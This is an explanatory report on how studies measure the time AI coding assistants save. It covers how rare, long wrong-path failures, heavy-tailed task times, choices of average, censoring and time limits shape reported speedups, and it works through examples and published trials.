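# Rare, Costly Failures in Measuring How Much Time AI Assistants Save

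## What a speedup figure measures and what it leaves out

An AI assistant is a language-model tool that a person uses while doing a task, such as a program that completes code as a developer types or one that edits files and runs tests by itself. Studies of these tools usually report a speedup, the percentage by which AI shortens the time a task takes, or a slowdown if tasks take longer with AI. Either figure is an average over many tasks and usually many people, and different patterns of gain and loss can produce the same average. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where people adopted the tools early and the work leaves detailed records.

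Suppose an assistant saves a developer about 20 minutes on most of her tasks. One day it suggests a plausible but incorrect bug fix, and she spends four hours building on it before discarding the work and starting again. Those four hours were a wrong path, a stretch of work that follows an AI suggestion and that the user later abandons or redoes. They cancelled out the time saved on twelve ordinary tasks. On almost any other day the assistant makes her faster, but whether it saved her time over the year depends on how often she follows a wrong path, and a speedup figure alone does not give that frequency.

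### Assistants in use in 2026

Coding tools differ in how much they do before a person looks at the result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) separates them into three generations. The first, autocomplete, suggests the next lines while the developer types, and GitHub Copilot brought it into wide use in 2022. The later two are agents, AI systems that take many steps on their own before reporting back. A synchronous agent takes a written request, edits several files, runs tests and revises its work while the developer watches and approves. An asynchronous agent works on a whole task unsupervised and returns a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that others review before it goes in. Chatbots are a separate kind of tool. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) describes them as writing snippets and explaining errors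 in a chat window, while the developer copies everything over by hand. The boundaries are blurring, since tools such as Claude Code and Codex can work with or without supervision.

Coding agents are now common. JetBrains, which sells such tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. Its *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% used agents at work at least weekly and 68% used them daily. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives a lower figure from a different sample. Among its respondents who use AI, 66% use coding agents and 63% use chatbots. They mostly use AI to write code in areas they already know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

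How much time one mistake can waste depends on the kind of tool. A developer rejects a bad completion in seconds, but an agent may have changed a dozen files before she looks. Because agents work independently, they can also finish a job that would have taken her all day. Demirer and colleagues point out that most published speedups still describe autocomplete and chatbots, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest time savings and losses from agents.

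### What a study has to fix first

Published results seem to conflict. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, cite field experiments that found 26% more tasks finished per week, a trial that found a 19% slowdown, and company data showing a 441% rise in code-review time. They argue that these results are compatible given their differences in method, scope and period. The results seem to conflict partly because researchers measure different things. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 different markers of productivity and related outcomes across the studies they reviewed. Even "task time" could mean a direct measurement, a percentage estimate, a rating on a scale or a remark in an interview.

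A study has to define what counts as a task before its speedup figure has a definite meaning. If people pick their tasks after learning whether they may use AI, they may pick different ones. They may also split one change into three, which raises the count of finished tasks without saving any time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the research organisation METR that avoided this by having developers list their tasks before a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each one.

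A speedup figure also depends on whether it measures working time or elapsed time. Working time is the time people spend on the task, while elapsed time runs from start to finish, including any waiting. Suppose a job takes a developer 45 minutes by hand. With an agent, she spends 5 minutes writing the request, the agent runs for 40, and she spends 10 checking the result. She has saved 30 minutes of working time and lost 10 minutes of elapsed time. When a three-hour run fails, she loses little working time if she had something else to do, but the task is still three hours late. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) builds a mathematical model around this distinction, in which the human attention per task falls while the average wait in the queue grows.

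Working time is the natural measure of hours saved, provided that it includes checking and repair by everyone who does them. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed the same developers twice. They reported spending less time on most activities, especially writing code, but more time reviewing it. Timing only the first draft would miss that extra review. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an extreme case from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. OpenAI's announcement said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the model's running time. The GDPval paper estimates a speedup of 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5, a 2025 model, when an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures.

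The standard for "finished" has to be the same with and without AI. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft, corrects two wrong figures and hands it over after 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and hands it over unchecked after 6. The second analyst appears to save 84 minutes and the first only 56, but somebody will have to spend time later dealing with the two wrong figures. In the METR trial, a task normally ended when the project accepted the code, and the recorded time included changes that reviewers had asked for. It therefore included much of the repair work, but not the work of fixing problems that surfaced months later.

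Finally, a speedup figure needs a baseline for work without AI, which has become harder to establish as AI use has spread. According to JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), one in five developers now writes no code without AI help. For them, "the time it would have taken without AI" refers to a way of working they have given up. Demirer and colleagues matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because many people who appear not to use AI today use it privately. This gets around the hidden use, but it means comparing two different years.

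### One week of work, several averages

Suppose the developer has five tasks that would take her 40, 50, 60, 80 and 120 minutes without AI. With AI the first four each take 20 minutes less. The fifth leads to the wrong path and takes 360 minutes. (No real study could observe the same person doing the same task afresh both ways.)

| Summary | Without AI (minutes) | With AI (minutes) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
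| Median | 60 | 40 | −33% |
| Geometric mean | 65 | 55 | −15% |
| Mean | 70 | 102 | +46% |
| 0.9 quantile | 120 | 360 | +200% |

The mean is the total divided by the number of tasks. The ratio of means is the mean with AI divided by the mean without it, here 102/70, or 1.46. This ratio tracks total time, which rose from 350 minutes to 510. The median is the middle value, so it doesn't reflect how bad the worst task was. The geometric mean is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back, or equivalently by multiplying the five times together and taking the fifth root. Doubling a ten-minute task changes it exactly as much as doubling a ten-hour task, so very long tasks weigh less than they do in the ordinary mean. Many studies estimate a ratio of geometric means without saying so, because a standard regression on the logarithm of time produces one. The mean of ratios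 is the average of the five tasks' individual ratios. It comes to 1.10, a slowdown of 10%.

A quantile of task times is the time that a given share of tasks do not exceed. The median is the 0.5 quantile, and the slowest tenth of tasks begins at the 0.9 quantile. With only five tasks, the 0.9 quantile is the longest time. A quantile effect is the difference between a quantile with AI and the same quantile without it. It compares two distributions, not individual tasks, because the slowest task with AI may not be the one that would have been slowest without it.

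So the same week's data support a speedup of 33% or 15%, or a slowdown of 10% or 46%. Real data can show a smaller spread. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026), a randomised experiment with the design tool Figma Make, the tool cut total time by 27%, but by 20% when the analysis gave each task equal weight, because one long task dominated the total. Lijo recommends the ratio of means, arguing that managers want to know about hours. That seems right for measuring total time saved, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few observations. Without the developer's fifth task, her ratio of means would show a saving of 35%.

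The longest tasks are also the ones a study is most likely to record badly. If an experiment stops everyone after two hours, the fifth task appears only as "more than 120 minutes". Statisticians call this censoring. It doesn't change the median in the example, but it makes the mean time with AI impossible to calculate.

### Long tasks and heavy tails

When the concern is total hours, a distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are common enough to make up much of the total. Probability theory uses a stricter definition, in which the chance of exceeding a time t, written P(T > t), shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as t grows. The lognormal and the power law both meet this definition.

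Task times are lognormal if their logarithms follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), which tends to happen when many independent factors multiply together. The probability that a task takes longer than t is then P(T > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, μ is the logarithm of the median time and σ sets the spread. If task times follow a power law instead, P(T > t) = (m/t)^α for every t above some minimum m, and a smaller α means a heavier tail.

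Under a power law with α = 2, a quarter of the tasks that last longer than any given time also last longer than twice that time, whether the starting point is an hour or a week. Under a lognormal, that share falls as the time increases. With a median of one hour and σ = 1, about 34% of the tasks that exceed two hours also exceed four, but only 15% of those that exceed eight also exceed sixteen. A lognormal always has a finite mean, but the mean of a power law with α of 1 or less is infinite, so the average of a sample tends to keep climbing as more tasks are added. A few hundred task times are usually too few to tell a wide lognormal from a power law.

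Rare failures can outweigh the time saved even when the distribution has neither shape. If the developer always gives up on a wrong path by the end of the day, she can never lose more than eight hours on it, so her losses are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense. Yet losing one day in every twenty tasks outweighs saving 20 minutes on each of the other nineteen. Bartolucci and Vivo also use the term loosely when they write that AI can lower the mean and make the right tail heavier, because some errors get through review and have to be fixed later. They derive this result from assumptions about review and rework, and do not establish how often real workplaces fit those assumptions.

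### What one figure can hide

A reported speedup of 20% could mean that everyone saves 20%, or that half the users save 40% and the rest save nothing. Savings probably vary a lot between users, partly because people use the tools so differently. In JetBrains' grouping of developers, about 31% have agents write most of their code (84% on average), while about 23% still write three quarters of theirs by hand.

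The speedup for a single person can vary just as widely from task to task. She may save time on routine code in an unfamiliar language and lose time on a program she knows well. This variation is easier to manage because she can learn which tasks suit the tool and use it only for those.

Rare large losses are harder to manage because they may come without warning. The same developer could give the same request to the same tool twice, getting a working fix once and losing an afternoon the other time. Choosing tasks well does not remove that risk, although noticing a wrong approach sooner would reduce the time lost. Small studies also tend to miss such losses. If one task in fifty goes badly wrong, a study with twenty AI-assisted tasks has about a two-in-three chance of including no such case, and if it does include one, that case may make the average look very bad. Researchers cannot tell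 from the recorded times alone whether a large loss was a rare accident or the task never suited the tool. As Lijo notes, a study in which each task is done only once, with AI or without, cannot identify the time saved on that particular task.

A median could also leave out rare, large savings. People sometimes get stuck for days without AI, and an assistant might get them moving again in ten minutes. One developer in the METR trial "wasted at least an hour" on an AI attempt before reverting it, but another, new to a feature of the version-control system Git, estimated that the work would have taken three hours more without AI. Lijo constructs a case in which a tool adds about 10% to the geometric mean but cuts total hours by about 10%, because it helps most on long tasks. There is also some experimental evidence that AI makes completion times more consistent. In *Design-System-Aware Development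 with AI* (2026), AI assistance cut the average time to build two interfaces with the Angular framework from 536 minutes to 164, and completion times varied less between developers across the platforms tested. But these developers were working from a detailed design, so they were probably less likely to pursue a wrong approach than they would be in an open-ended search for a bug.

Evidence on which pattern prevails comes from randomised trials, observational records and self-reports. In a randomised trial, chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks, so any other difference between the groups is due to chance. Observational records, such as the GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers that Demirer and colleagues analysed, cover far more work but are open to selection effects. These are biases that arise when people or tasks stay out of a study, or out of one of its groups, for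 reasons linked to the result. Self-reports can capture episodes that no log contains, but Wittig and colleagues found that perceived effects are more often positive than objectively measured ones. Answers can also vary widely over time. In the Atlassian survey covered by InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who said that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% within a year.

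## How a few very long tasks can cancel a typical saving

Suppose a developer has a hundred tasks that would each take her 60 minutes without AI. With an assistant, 95 of them take 40 minutes. On the other five she takes a wrong approach, and each takes 440 minutes, including the recovery. Her median task time falls by 33%, from 60 minutes to 40, and her geometric mean falls by about 25%, to 45 minutes. But her total is 6,000 minutes both without AI (100 × 60) and with it (95 × 40 + 5 × 440).

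The total depends heavily on the number of wrong paths. With three instead of five, she would save 13% of her hours, and with seven she would lose 13%. Her median would be 40 minutes in all three cases.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the share of tasks that go wrong, L the average loss in minutes on those tasks, and S the average saving in minutes on the rest. Total hours stay the same when

p × L = (1 − p) × S

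In the example, the expected loss (0.05 × 380) and the expected saving (0.95 × 20) are both 19 minutes per task. The break-even failure rate is S / (S + L), here 20/400, or 5%. At a given failure rate p, the average loss that cancels the saving is (1 − p) × S / p. If one task in ten goes wrong, an average loss of three hours cancels a 20-minute saving on the others. If one in a hundred goes wrong, the average loss has to reach 33 hours. Most people would abandon a one-hour task long before that, so on short tasks, losses of several hours on a few tasks in every hundred are more likely to cancel the saving.

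Because L is an average, one case can dominate it. If four wrong paths waste 100 minutes each and a fifth wastes 1,500, the average is also 380. The developer's records show a substantial saving until the fifth one happens.

Percentages can mislead when tasks differ in length. If a tool saves 30% on each of ten one-hour tasks but adds 30% to one ten-hour task, it saves no time overall, because the three hours lost on the long task cancel the three saved on the short ones. Few people would call that overrun a disaster.

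Avoiding a few very long tasks can also cancel a typical slowdown. Suppose that without AI the developer would finish 95 tasks in 40 minutes each and get stuck on the other five, which would take 440 minutes each. With AI, every task takes 60 minutes, because she spends time writing requests and checking answers but never gets stuck. Her median rises by 50% and her geometric mean by 33%, while her total again stays at 6,000 minutes.

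### Times that vary on every task

Real task times do not fall into two neat groups. Suppose instead that they are lognormal both with and without AI. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), so a wider spread raises the mean even if the median stays where it is. Let b be the mean log time with AI minus the mean log time without it, and let s1 and s0 be the spreads (standard deviations) of log time with and without AI. The ratio of means is then

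exp(b + (s1² − s0²)/2)

For lognormal times, exp(b) is both the ratio of medians and the ratio of geometric means. If AI makes the median 20% shorter, b = ln 0.8 = −0.223. A rise of 2 × 0.223 = 0.446 in the squared spread exactly cancels that saving in the mean. If the spread starts at 0.8, its square has to rise from 0.64 to 1.086, which makes the new spread about 1.04. With a median of one hour before AI, the two distributions compare as follows.

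| Summary | Without AI (minutes) | With AI (minutes) | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 60 | 48 | −20% |
| Mean | 83 | 83 | 0% |
| 0.9 quantile | 167 | 183 | +9% |
| 0.99 quantile | 386 | 542 | +41% |

AI shortens task times at every percentile up to about the 82nd and lengthens them above that. These times show no separate group of failures, and the cutoff for the slowest tenth of tasks rises by only 16 minutes. A developer doing these tasks might never think the tool had gone badly wrong.

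The squared spread must rise by 0.446 whatever its starting value. If someone's work mixes ten-minute fixes with week-long projects, the spread without AI might already be 1.5, and an increase to 1.64 would be enough. So when task lengths already vary a lot, a fairly modest widening can undo a 20% saving.

A narrower spread saves time in the same way. If AI reduces the spread from 0.8 to 0.6 without changing the median, total hours fall by 13%. The median could then rise by 15% before total hours returned to their original level.

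An assistant may well help most on the tasks that would have taken longest, which narrows the spread of log times, and also add unpredictable gains and losses. Suppose the first effect alone would shrink the spread from 0.8 to 0.64, and the second has a spread of 0.67 on the log scale. If the two are independent, the squares of their spreads add, and the overall spread is about 0.93. With a 20% shorter median, total hours then fall by 11%. Without the extra help on long tasks, the unpredictable gains and losses would have cancelled the whole saving from the shorter median.

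### The retransformation problem

Health economists ran into this difficulty decades ago, because medical spending also has many modest values and a few enormous ones. They often ran regressions on the logarithm of spending and then had to convert the results back into dollars. Exponentiating a predicted logarithm gives something close to a geometric mean, which is too low for planning a budget. The website Healthcare Economist illustrates the gap with invented figures for Medicare, the American insurance programme for older people. In its example, spending averages $6,516 per person, but the simple conversion gives $4,853.

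Duan (1983) proposed a correction called smearing. The analyst takes each observation's error on the log scale, exponentiates it, and averages the results. Multiplying the simple conversion by that average gives an estimate of the ordinary mean. In the Medicare illustration, this estimate is $6,725, which is about 3% too high, while the simple conversion was 26% too low.

Smearing does not correct a comparison between AI and no AI if the analyst uses one correction factor for both groups, because the factor multiplies both means and cancels out of their ratio. In the hundred-task example, the ratio stays at 0.75 and the apparent saving at 25%. Manning (1998), in *The logged dependent variable, heteroscedasticity, and the retransformation problem*, addressed the relevant case, where the errors are more spread out for some observations than for others.

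Manning later described the remedies in a mailing-list reply, *lnskew question* (2002). If the errors are normal, the analyst adds half of each group's squared spread to that group's exponent, which gives the lognormal formula above. If the errors are not normal but their spread differs between groups, the analyst can compute a separate smearing factor for each group. In the example, the factor is 1 without AI and 1.33 with it, and multiplying 0.75 by 1.33 brings the ratio back to 1. Another option is a generalised linear model with a log link, a type of regression that estimates the logarithm of the mean instead of the mean of the logarithms.

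Applying the lognormal formula to the hundred tasks would give a saving of 14% when the true figure is zero, because the formula assumes that times follow a bell curve on a log scale, and times of 40 and 440 minutes do not. Separate smearing gives the right answer, but in a simple comparison of two groups it just reproduces the ratio of the ordinary means, so it depends just as much on a few long tasks. In *Estimating Log Models*, Manning and Mullahy (1999) compared several estimators on simulated data and found that skewed errors, extreme values or unequal spreads could appreciably bias some of them and make others much less precise. The same difficulty arises in any trial that regresses the logarithm of task time, including METR's trial with open-source developers.

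The 25% fall in the geometric mean correctly describes the hundred tasks, and it may be the more useful figure for somebody who wants to know what usually happens. But it isn't a reliable estimate of hours saved unless the spread of log times is about the same with and without AI, which researchers can check.

### Giving up after an hour

So far the developer has stayed on each wrong path to the end. Suppose she instead gives up on the assistant after 60 minutes without a working result and does the task by hand. The 95 good tasks still take 40 minutes each. The five bad ones take 60 wasted minutes plus 60 minutes of ordinary work. Her total is 95 × 40 + 5 × 120 = 4,400 minutes, a saving of about 27%. The assistant fails as often as before, but she loses one hour to each failure instead of more than six.

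The saving depends on when she gives up on a task. She saves 22% if she sets the limit at two hours and 12% if she sets it at four. With a 30-minute limit she would lose time, because no task succeeds that quickly. She would abandon all hundred and spend 90 minutes on each. In practice successful tasks take varying amounts of time, so any limit cuts off some attempts that were about to work.

The calculation also assumes that she can return to the task as if she had never started. She might have to untangle the assistant's changes first. If that takes half an hour each time, her saving falls to 24%. Or she may have learned something during the failed hour that makes the manual work faster.

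A more serious problem is that the rule only catches failures that are visible when the hour is up. Suppose two of the five wrong paths look finished after 40 minutes, but the mistake is discovered later and these tasks still take 440 minutes. The saving is then 16%. Checking finished work more carefully would help with those two tasks, but a stricter time limit would not.

### Restarts in search programs

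Computer scientists studied a similar problem in programs that search for puzzle solutions, schedules and plans. Such a program makes one choice at a time and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. It can get stuck for a very long time in a part of the search far from any solution.

In *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) ran a program of this kind 10,000 times on one puzzle, a partly completed grid to be filled in so that no symbol repeated in a row or column. The runs differed only in how the program randomly broke ties between equally good choices. Half the runs finished after backing up at most once, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 steps back. As the runs accumulated, the median number of steps back quickly settled at 1, while the average kept jumping around. Since the puzzle was the same every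 time, the differences in difficulty came from the path each run happened to take.

The remedy was to stop each run after a fixed number of steps and start again with different random choices. In an earlier paper, *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization* (Gomes, Selman and Kautz, 1998), this cut the time for one delivery-planning problem from 108 minutes to 95 seconds. The limit had to be about right. The program needed an average of 1,861 steps back to solve the problem when it restarted after 16, but about 148,000 when it restarted after 4 and about 308,000 when it restarted after 128,000. On a different planning problem, where the run times showed no heavy tail, restarts only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23.

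Lorenz (2017) shows in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* that restarting a program always shortens its expected running time if the median is less than half the mean. A run cut off at the median succeeds half the time, so the program needs two attempts on average, each no longer than the median. Lognormal times meet this condition only if their spread exceeds about 1.18. Restarts can still help below that, but Lorenz found the benefit marginal up to a spread of about 0.8. For the lognormal distributions in the table above, restarting at the best possible time limit would cut the mean by less than 2% without AI and by about 14% with it. For heavier tails, *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarts shorten the expected time for practically every long-tailed distribution in common use.

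These results assume that each new attempt is independent of the last. If that were true for the developer, she could give up after 60 minutes, start again with the assistant, and face another 5% risk of failure. Her average would be about 43 minutes per task, slightly better than the 44 she gets by switching to manual work. But if the assistant fails again on the same five tasks, the second attempt wastes another hour on each, and her average rises to 47. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) makes the same point about programs, where restarts work only if each one explores something different. On one class of problem, restarts made every search method tested slower.

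A new session with an AI assistant is probably somewhere in between. The model's answers vary from run to run, but the code, the ambiguous bug report and the developer's own mistaken idea of the cause may all stay the same. The programs could also check a solution with certainty, whereas the developer may accept a wrong fix. The researchers could find a good limit by running one problem thousands of times, but she does each task once and has to guess from experience with other tasks. The search results are good evidence that abandoning long attempts can save time when the variation comes from luck, but they don't show how much of an assistant's variation comes from luck.

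### Long tasks before AI

The hundred-task example assumed that every task takes exactly an hour without AI, but people have always got stuck on some of their work. Jones and Cullum (2019), in *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset*, examined about 10,000 tasks that 22 developers at one software company estimated between 2004 and 2014. Tasks estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, with a geometric mean of 1.1. Tasks estimated at 100 hours took 63 hours on average, with a geometric mean of 38. If the times were lognormal, the spread (the standard deviation of log time) was roughly 0.65 for the short tasks and 1.0 for the long ones. The company often split large requests into smaller tasks before starting them, which probably removed some of the longest jobs from the records.

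METR has timed skilled people on the tasks it uses to test AI systems. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares successful attempts at the same task and describes a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.78 as a reasonable fit. About 80% of attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's estimated true length. Since the task was the same within each comparison, this variation comes from the people and how their attempts happened to go.

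The true tail may be heavier than a lognormal's. In a comment on the forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a data science student who had reanalysed the individual human times reported an excess kurtosis of 8.2 in the log times, after allowing for differences between tasks. Excess kurtosis measures how much of a distribution's variation comes from extreme values, and it is zero for a bell curve. The log times were also skewed towards slow attempts, and a Student-t distribution fitted them better than a bell curve, which has lighter tails. The analysis is informal, and a few extreme attempts can produce a high kurtosis. Taken literally, the Student-t fit would also make the mean time infinite, so it can only describe the range of times that METR observed.

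That range leaves out the worst cases. According to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025), the people METR timed could drop tasks on which they were making no progress, and most had to stop at about eight hours. Only successful attempts counted towards a task's length. In the post's example, one task takes 1 to 10 hours and another takes 1 to 100, with every duration equally likely. Successful attempts within eight hours would average about 4.5 hours for both, although the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5. The human times therefore understate how often unaided work takes very long.

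Lengths vary even more across different tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a power law with an exponent of about 1.3 for human task times above four hours. With that exponent, about 41% of the tasks that exceed any given length in that range also exceed twice that length. This is weak evidence about an ordinary workload, because the power law is a modelling assumption and researchers choose how many long tasks go into a test set.

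Large projects provide stronger evidence of a heavy tail. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, collected records of 5,392 information technology projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost what was budgeted, but the average ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8. One job with a budget of $1,500 cost $425,000. A power law fitted the large overruns better than a lognormal did. In the notation of the previous section, its exponent α was 1.3 for cost, 1.6 for effort and 2.3 for schedule (the paper's figures are one higher because it defines the exponent differently). With an exponent of 1.6, about a third of the projects that exceed any given large overrun in effort also exceed twice that overrun.

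Effort is the closest of these measures to working time, but only 158 projects had data on it. Overruns are also measured against an estimate, so they can come from a low estimate as well as from slow work. But the sample excluded cancelled projects, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues expect would have made the results worse. They attribute the overruns to problems in one component spreading to others that depend on it. If so, a one-hour bug fix should be less at risk than a year-long project.

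The shape of the tail remains uncertain. *Revealing Task Driven Knowledge Worker Behaviors in Open Source Software Communities* (2017) found that a stretched exponential fitted bug-fixing times in the programming tool Eclipse better than a lognormal or a power law. Its tail is thinner than a power law's, but the fitted curve's mean is still about 19 times its median. Times in bug records probably include a lot of waiting, so working time may vary less. In all of these sources, the mean was well above the typical value long before anyone used an AI assistant.

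The number of wrong paths with AI is therefore not enough to judge the total. Suppose that without AI the developer would have got stuck for 440 minutes on three of her hundred tasks and spent 60 minutes on each of the others, for a total of 7,140 minutes. With AI, five other tasks lead to wrong paths. If the assistant also helps her finish the first three in 40 minutes each, her total is 6,000 minutes and she saves 16%. If it doesn't help with those three, she has eight very long tasks and a total of 7,200 minutes, slightly more than without AI. Her median falls by 33% in both cases. Whether AI saves her time depends on how it changes the time she spends on very long tasks, so her longest tasks without AI need equally careful records.

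## Experiments with set tasks and time limits

One way to compare long tasks with and without AI is to give many people the same task and randomly choose who may use an assistant. Participants then can't pick an easier task after learning which group they are in, and differences between tasks can't widen the spread of times. Some of the best-known speedup figures come from such experiments. But the task must be one that strangers can finish in a few hours at most, which limits how much time anyone can lose.

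### The slowest participants in two early trials

Peng and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, reported that GitHub Copilot cut the time for a programming task by 55.8%. They recruited 95 freelance programmers in 2022 and asked them to write a small web server in JavaScript. They timed each participant from receiving the starting code until a version first passed all twelve tests. The 35 people who finished with Copilot averaged 71 minutes, and the 35 who finished without it averaged 161. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction was 21% to 89%.

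Four participants took more than 300 minutes, and none of them had Copilot. They were about a ninth of the finishers in their group but accounted for at least a fifth of its total time. Peng and colleagues say that their result holds up without these four, but excluding them lowers their group's average to at most 143 minutes and the reduction in time with Copilot to at most 50%. If the four averaged 450 minutes, the reduction among everyone else was about 42%. The slowest people therefore raised the reported reduction noticeably, but most of the saving came from the others.

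It is also unclear how those four spent the five hours. The clock kept running during breaks, so some of the long times may include lunch. Pay fell from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for anything over 150 minutes, so participants had little reason to hurry after that point.

A later trial at Google shows the opposite pattern. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) asked 96 of the company's engineers to add a logging service to ten existing files, working in C++. Half of them could use three AI features that completed code, adjusted pasted code and made edits from written requests. The researchers counted only time spent in the code editor and related tools, so their measure is closer to working time. Their best estimate was that the AI features reduced this time by 21%, with a 95% interval from about 40% less time to 3% more.

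That estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of time. The mean times were 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, a reduction of only 16%. The regression would be expected to show a larger reduction than the means if times varied more with AI. The published standard errors imply standard deviations of about 64 minutes with AI and 55 without, even though the AI group was faster on average. The regression's adjustments for experience and working habits do not explain the gap, because the unadjusted difference in log times corresponds to a reduction of roughly 25%.

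This could be a small sign of a heavier tail, but the evidence is weak. With fewer than fifty people in each group, a difference of that size in the spread would often arise by chance. The saving in ordinary means is also uncertain, with an interval from about 42 minutes saved to 6 minutes lost. No one in either group took longer than 271 minutes, so the wider spread did not come from anyone losing a whole day.

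### What happens to people who do not finish

When an experiment has a time limit, very long attempts go unfinished, and the measured time savings depend on how the researchers count them. Suppose a hundred people each do a task by hand in an hour, and a hundred others do it with AI. With AI, 95 people need 40 minutes and five need 440, so both groups would average an hour if everyone could finish. If the experiment stops everyone after two hours and the researchers leave out the five unfinished attempts, AI appears to save 33% of the time. If they count those attempts as 120 minutes each, it appears to save 27%.

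The error can also make AI look worse than it is. Suppose the five people who need 440 minutes are in the group without AI, the other 95 in that group need 40 minutes, and everyone with AI needs 60. The true averages are again equal, but leaving out the unfinished attempts makes AI look 50% slower. Statistical methods for censored times can use the fact that an attempt lasted at least two hours, but no method can determine from the data whether it would have lasted three hours or thirty.

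*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022) reports an experiment whose result depends on how failed attempts are counted. Its 24 participants, almost all students, each did one short Python task with Copilot and another with the editor's ordinary code completion, with a limit of 20 minutes per task. Those who finished took 9 minutes 18 seconds on average with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds without it. But five attempts with Copilot failed, compared with two without. Counting every failure as 20 minutes brings the two averages to within about 20 seconds of each other, and the failed attempts might have lasted much longer without the limit.

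The recordings show that in three of the five Copilot failures, the tool generated incorrect code and the participant got stuck trying to repair it. One of these participants had to extract the links from a web page, and Copilot suggested a regular expression, a text-matching pattern that is very hard to get right for this job. The participant kept trying to fix it until time ran out and overlooked the better approach of parsing the page's structure. The other two Copilot failures and both failures without Copilot came from inexperience with the libraries or tools involved.

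One attempt with Copilot was also unusually slow on the easiest task, deleting two columns from a data file. Seven people with Copilot finished in one to eight minutes, but the eighth took just over 20, which raised the group's average from about 4 minutes to 6. Vaithilingam and colleagues do not attribute the delay to a bad suggestion. The difference in failures between the tools was not statistically significant, and Copilot has improved a great deal since 2022. Still, the three failures that began with incorrect code are direct evidence that a suggestion can start a user on a wrong approach from which they do not recover before time runs out.

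*How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) set a 25-minute limit for 62 participants using AI and 14 working without it. A larger share of the AI group completed each part of the task, but the limit was a serious obstacle for many people. These completion rates give only one point on the distribution of times, the share of people who finish within 25 minutes. The group that is ahead at that point could still have the same share of people working after three hours as the other group, or a larger share.

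### Learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The difference in average time between the groups was not statistically significant. However, the AI group scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz about the library afterwards, and weaker knowledge of the library could make later debugging slower.

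The researchers watched the screen recordings to see how participants spent their time. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant, and up to six minutes on a single question. Anthropic, which supported the research, notes in its summary that 11 minutes is about 30% of the time allowed. This overhead was large for some participants and very small for others. It differs from following a wrong path because the assistant's answer may still be good.

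How people used the assistant mattered more. The four who had it write all the code took 19.5 minutes on average, while another four, who repeatedly asked it to check or debug their work, took 31. Shen and Tamkin's averages for six patterns of use imply an overall mean of about 23.5 minutes with AI, compared with a median of 19. Leaving out the four who averaged 31 minutes would lower the mean to 22. Relying on the assistant for debugging may have slowed them down, or they may have turned to it because they were already stuck.

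A very long failure with the assistant was almost impossible in this experiment, because anyone who got stuck could ask it for complete, correct code for either task. The time limit mostly hid how long slow attempts without AI would have taken. Four of the 26 people without the assistant failed to finish the second task, while everyone with it succeeded. If the analysis counted those four at 35 minutes and they actually needed an hour, the average without AI is almost four minutes too low.

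In an earlier pilot with 20 participants, 90% of those with AI finished, compared with 60% of those without, and the AI group was significantly faster. In the recordings, people without AI struggled with basic Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added hints about that syntax for the main study and found no significant time saving. The pilot was small, so the difference between the two studies may be partly chance. But it fits the idea that much of the assistant's benefit came from helping people who would otherwise have got stuck on something trivial.

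The numbers of people who did not finish are the closest these experiments come to counting very long tasks.

| Experiment | Time limit | Unfinished without AI | Unfinished with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peng and colleagues | None | 15 of 50 | 10 of 45 |
| Vaithilingam and colleagues | 20 minutes | 2 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Shen and Tamkin, pilot | 35 minutes | 40% | 10% |
| Paradis and colleagues | None stated | 2 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
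| Shen and Tamkin, main study | 35 minutes | 4 of 26 | 0 of 26 |

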